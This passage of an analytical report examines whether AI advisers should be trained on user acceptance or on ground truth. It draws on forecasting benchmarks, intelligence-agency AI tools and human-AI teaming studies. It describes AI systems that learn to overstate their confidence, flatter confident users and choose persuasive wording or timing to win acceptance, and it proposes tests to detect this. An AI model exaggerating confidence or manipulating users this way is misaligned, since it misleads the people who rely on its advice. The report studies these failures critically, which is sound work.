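| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems.

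The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would do now. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the same weakness. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) also pointed to the superforecasters' clear lead on questions from prediction markets, but by July an AI system had overtaken them on those questions. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence of parity because the professionals forecast at the same time as the AI.

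It isn't clear how much of this progress came from training on outcomes. The leading system on ForecastBench, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. Another company, Torchcast, uses some models it trained itself, but the institute doesn't say what Torchcast trained them on.

Ministers also need answers to questions that these contests rarely include. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that policy often depends on conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI probably still trailed the best human forecasters on conditional questions. Researchers at the institute are now studying the problem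 with a strategy game, because they can replay it with one decision changed.

### What have the agencies said about their AI tools?

In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans to give employees AI "coworkers". According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these tools will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against the standards of analysis. Ellis said they wouldn't do analysts' thinking for them. But key judgments are a report's main conclusions, so a tool that drafts them could influence what analysts think. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. It had also used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says nobody was involved in writing it.

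Other officials have emphasized speed. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the CIA can't wait for a risk-free approach. In *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the cybersecurity chief of the NSA, which intercepts communications, says that AI can speed up work that takes days or weeks.

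These statements describe what the tools do, but not how they learn from analysts' feedback. They give no grounds for inferring that any agency has tuned a system on whether analysts accept its advice, and they don't show that any agency has trained one on outcomes.

Compliance with analytic standards is a different training target from both ground truth and human acceptance. A report can cite its sources properly, consider alternatives and use the approved words for probability, and still be wrong. But outcomes can't measure everything that analysts do. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) counts weighing competing interpretations and bringing out dissent as part of the core of their work. A dissenting view can be worth reporting even if events later prove it wrong.

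An agency could still test the forecasts its tools produce. It would store the AI's first probability and the analyst's final one, then score both once the outcome was known. If the AI's forecasts were better whenever the two differed, a model trained on the analysts' corrections would learn to make worse forecasts.

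## Should acceptance ever count in training?

Developers can reasonably use acceptance to help decide when an adviser interrupts, but not to decide what it reports as true. This separation is hard to keep, because rewarding only good final decisions can still produce an adviser that exaggerates. On matters of taste and personal priorities, the user's choice is part of the right answer.

### The case for counting it

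Correct advice has no benefit if nobody follows it. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, so correcting the few bad alerts would probably change fewer treatments than persuading clinicians to act on the good ones. Alert fatigue shows that clinicians' attention is also limited, and a label that records only whether an alert was correct leaves out the attention needed to read it.

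Users also know things that the labels omit. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes software that recommended box sizes in Alibaba's warehouses. The software didn't account for some items folding or compressing, so packers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. At a car-parts retailer, merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time. Their changes raised profits on products with growing sales, perhaps because the tool had little history to learn from, but reduced profitability by almost 6% overall. Overrides can therefore reveal what the software is missing, but a developer who treated every override as a correction would have copied many of the merchants' mistakes.

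### Is the most accurate adviser the best teammate?

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a person and an AI making smaller errors together than either would alone. This requires the two to make different mistakes. People seem to notice when the AI makes the same mistakes they do. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), participants ignored the AI more on tasks where its expertise added little to their own.

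Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argued that developers should train for the team's results. In their model, the user either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake costs β points, and solving the problem costs λ points of effort. If the user is right with probability a, accepting is worthwhile when the AI's confidence is at least

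a − λ/(1 + β).

For a user who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the user ignores the AI, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't help. A simple model that can't do well everywhere should therefore be trained to do well on cases where the user will rely on it.

In an illustration on artificial data, training for the team lowered a simple model's accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the points per decision from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, the points per decision fell with both kinds of model the researchers tried. They attributed this to a mismatch between the points and the training formula, which rewards the AI in proportion to its confidence in the right answer.

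That formula isn't a proper scoring rule. With the values above, an AI that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.36 points if it reports 80% and 0.60 if it reports 100%. It scores higher by overstating its confidence, even though this simulated user would accept the answer either way. No real people took part, and the model assumes users take the stated confidence at face value.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, added trust to the model. Their simulated users ignore the AI when they feel confident. When unsure, they follow it as often as it has agreed with them on the cases where they felt confident. The researchers trained one AI to copy people's confident judgments and another on ground truth, with more weight on cases where people were unsure. The software then showed the answer of whichever AI was more confident. The task was to identify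 dog breeds and everyday objects in photographs:

| Adviser | AI's accuracy | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.1% |
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Trained to copy confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained on the truth where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Switching between the last two | 82.6% | 75.1% |

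The switching system did best, but it would have done even better without the simulated user. It also earns trust through sycophancy, because one of its two parts learns to agree with confident users. This does no harm in the simulation, where confident users never change their minds, but a real radiologist who was confident and wrong might have reconsidered if the AI had disagreed. An AI that gave useless advice on hard cases would earn just as much trust this way.

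### When the best advice isn't the best treatment

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study adherence-aware advice, which takes account of how likely people are to follow it. Suppose treatment A gives a benefit of 10 and patients follow a recommendation to take it 40% of the time. Treatment B gives 7 and they follow it 90% of the time. If ignored advice gives 0, the expected benefits are

- recommending A: 0.4 × 10 = 4
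- recommending B: 0.9 × 7 = 6.3

An adviser rewarded for patients' benefit will recommend B, even though A is better for anyone who takes it. The most useful recommendation therefore does not match the true ranking of the treatments.

The result depends on patients following the two recommendations at different rates. If they followed both 60% of the time, A would be better, with a value of 6 against 4.2 for B. The result also depends on what patients do when they ignore the advice. If they fall back on a usual treatment worth 5, recommending A gives 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, and recommending B gives 6.3 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8. A is the better recommendation whenever the usual treatment is worth more than 4.6.

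The doctor may also be able to recommend A first and then offer B to those who refuse. The expected benefit is then 4 + 0.6 × 7 × r, where r is the share of refusers who accept B. If r is above 55%, the doctor does more good this way than by recommending B alone, and she can give the true ranking.

When one decision leads to another, follow-rates can matter even if they are the same for all advice. Suppose usual care is worth 5. A new treatment is worth 10 with the right follow-up and −10 with the follow-up doctors normally give. If doctors follow each recommendation 60% of the time, recommending the new treatment and its follow-up gives

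0.6 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2,

which is worse than giving no advice. The new treatment is worth recommending only if doctors follow more than 75% of recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring this problem can be arbitrarily large. In their simulation of machine repairs, it reached 13% of the achievable return. When developers don't know the follow-rate, the paper's cautious method is to plan for the lowest plausible one.

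### Is this manipulation?

A doctor who reads "Recommended: B" may well conclude, falsely, that B works better, when the system recommended it because of a prediction about how people would behave. The 40% of patients who would have taken A each lose 3 points of benefit. If A later becomes easier to take, the system may never detect this, because it has stopped recommending A. If follow-rates also differ between groups, a patient could get a worse recommendation because similar people refused the better one.

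On the other hand, good doctors already consider whether a patient will follow a treatment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%. Whether a patient keeps taking a drug affects the result, just as the patient's kidney function does. A drug may therefore do a patient more good than the alternative partly because the patient is more likely to keep taking it.

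A useful test is whether the advice would still work if the user knew how the system had chosen it. Suppose treatment A works better, but most people give it up, and treatment B is easier to keep taking. Telling the patient this passes the test and leaves a determined patient free to choose A. Calling B "best" without explanation fails, because the advice then relies on the patient misunderstanding the ranking.

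### Using acceptance only to decide when to interrupt

One way to divide the work is to train the verdict on ground truth and use acceptance only to decide when to show it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested the timing part on records from 535 programmers who used GitHub Copilot. Their rule is to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least

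(time to check it + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion).

If checking and waiting take 6 seconds, writing the code takes 40 and editing the suggestion takes 10, the threshold is 6/(40 − 10), or 20%. The researchers couldn't estimate these times well, so in practice they relied on the predicted chance of acceptance.

At one setting, their filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions. Programmers had rejected 91.3% of those, but the other 8.7% made up about a fifth of all the suggestions they had accepted. The acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to about 38%, so a developer who watched only that rate would have missed the loss. A gentler setting would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions and lost about 6% of the accepted ones.

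In one study, acceptance worked badly as a way to choose what to suggest. Researchers took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used a model of acceptance to choose how much of each solution to show. When the program already contained a line or more of the solution, the model often scored a short fragment highest, because a fragment contains little that could be wrong and is therefore easy to accept. For over 60 problems, the top-scoring suggestion came from the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was only the first token.

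If the filter can also choose between several wordings of the same verdict, it will pick the one users are most likely to accept, which rewards persuasion. The developer should therefore fix the wording before the filter runs. The filter could still hide correct warnings that users dislike, so the threshold for showing a serious warning should be lower. OpenAI's formula for code review does this by including the harm the bug would cause.

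### Rewarding the final decision

A developer could instead reward the adviser when the user's final decision is correct. The label is then ground truth, but the reward still depends on influencing the user.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people questions such as which period a painting came from. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. The researchers modeled how people responded and used this model to find the displayed confidence that would make final answers most accurate. The method couldn't change the AI's answer, but it learned to overstate the AI's confidence.

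In a test with British participants, exaggerating the AI's confidence raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points compared with showing the original figures. The AI was right on almost 90% of these questions, and people had been giving its advice too little weight, even though the researchers had told them in the first round roughly how accurate it was.

Users therefore did worse with honest figures than with exaggerated ones in this experiment. But the exaggeration applied to wrong answers as well as right ones, and users might learn to discount the figures over time. The study didn't test experts or long-term use. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use, though they also suggest viewing it as a nudge. The method fails the disclosure test, because a user who knew that the system displayed 70% as 90% would adjust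 for it. Scoring the displayed probability with a proper scoring rule would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but only if the developer doesn't also reward the final decision.

### Learning when to stay silent

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a system to speak only when its estimate was likely to be better than the user's. In their experiment, 1,096 people estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Apart from a group that got no advice, participants made an estimate first and could revise it if the software displayed its own. The training label recorded which of the two was closer to what the defendant had actually done. The score below is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better:

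| When people saw the advice | Score | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the system expected to do better | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when the advice really was better | 0.825 | 72.3% |

Showing advice at random times rather than always more than doubled the acceptance rate, but people's estimates were slightly worse. People seem to have accepted advice more readily because it was rarer. The acceptance rate was also nearly the same for random and perfect timing, although the scores were far apart.

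Noti and Chen kept the risk model separate from the component that decided when to show advice, so the risk model was not rewarded for biasing its estimates to influence people. Selectively withholding advice can still influence them. With the learned timing, people wrongly classed fewer defendants as likely violators than when they always saw the advice (22.9% against 38.0%), but they missed more of the real ones (51.4% against 41.8%). These differences arose even though every figure shown was the model's actual estimate. If a developer rewarded the timing by how often users changed their minds, the system could also learn to show advice when they were easiest to sway. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) models how each user responds to advice, which could help a system avoid pointless interruptions or find the people who are easiest to persuade.

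### Showing the evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check factual statements with help from an AI. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 statements and beat unaided people overall, but unaided people did better on the 280 statements where it was least confident. On those 280, people saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

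Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. The best overall arrangement used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the AI or people alone.

After people had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all. An AI can also argue for one side without stating a verdict, by choosing quotations that leave out the contrary evidence. A developer who rewards the choice of quotations should therefore check it for omissions rather than ask whether it changed the user's mind.

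For the two treatments, the screen could likewise rank A above B for patients who take them, show the evidence for that ranking, and state separately how many patients stay on each. The doctor could then discuss with the patient why people stop taking A.

### Questions with no ground truth

Some questions have no answer independent of the people involved. Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as an area where people are more accurate than AI by definition. If a programming team prefers short function names, its rejection of a longer one is the right label for that team. If a minister cares more about a border dispute than a trade dispute, the minister's choice shows which to cover first, but it isn't evidence of how likely either is to get worse.

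Most decisions combine facts with preferences. Suppose an operation relieves pain in 80% of patients and leaves 10% with lasting numbness, while an injection relieves pain in 60% and leaves 1% with numbness. Those figures have a ground truth. Compared with the injection, the operation raises the chance of relief by 20 percentage points and the chance of numbness by 9. A patient who thinks numbness is more than 2.2 times as bad as pain relief is good should choose the injection, and medical records can't show that this preference is wrong.

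The developer can use choices like this to learn what patients value, as long as the choices don't alter the 80% or the 10%. The choice must also come from the patient, because a doctor who clicks "accept" on the operation hasn't recorded the patient's preference.

Persuasion is harder to detect here because nobody can check a changed preference against an outcome. Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests that users' ratings of the AI might not reveal it either. An adviser trained on patients' final choices could learn to influence those choices so that they are easier to predict. One precaution is to ask what matters to the patient before showing any recommendation, then describe the options in fixed wording. Checking the preference again a week later would also help, although the adviser may have created even a stable preference.

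### Tests for bought acceptance

**Evaluations should report follow-rates for right and wrong advice separately.** If both rise by the same amount, users are following the adviser more without becoming more selective. Evaluations should also record the user's answer before they see the advice, because agreement that already existed isn't influence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) does this with teams answering quiz questions. It counts good switches (from a wrong answer to a right one) separately from bad switches (from right to wrong). Most switches were good, and the teams got 81.7% of answers right, compared with just over a third for the people alone.

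Developers can safely test how people respond to wrong advice by using old cases whose outcomes they know. To isolate persuasion, they should choose a set of wrong verdicts and have the old and new versions of the adviser each write explanations for them. Participants shouldn't know which version they are reading. If they accept the wrong verdicts more often with the new version's explanations, better accuracy can't be the reason, because the verdicts are identical. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 20% to 30% would take about 290 responses for each version, or more if each participant judges many cases. Developers should tell participants afterwards which advice was wrong.

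**Reversing the user's stated view** shows how much it sways the adviser. The developer gives the adviser the same case three times: with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. This needs no human participants, so developers can run it on thousands of cases before each release. Suppose the adviser is right 85% of the time with no opinion, 95% with a correct one and 60% with an incorrect one. Some influence is reasonable, since a radiologist's opinion is evidence. But at these rates, taking users' opinions into account improves accuracy only if users are right more than 71% of the time. Even then, the developer should report the 60% separately, because an average would hide how little the adviser helps users when they are wrong.
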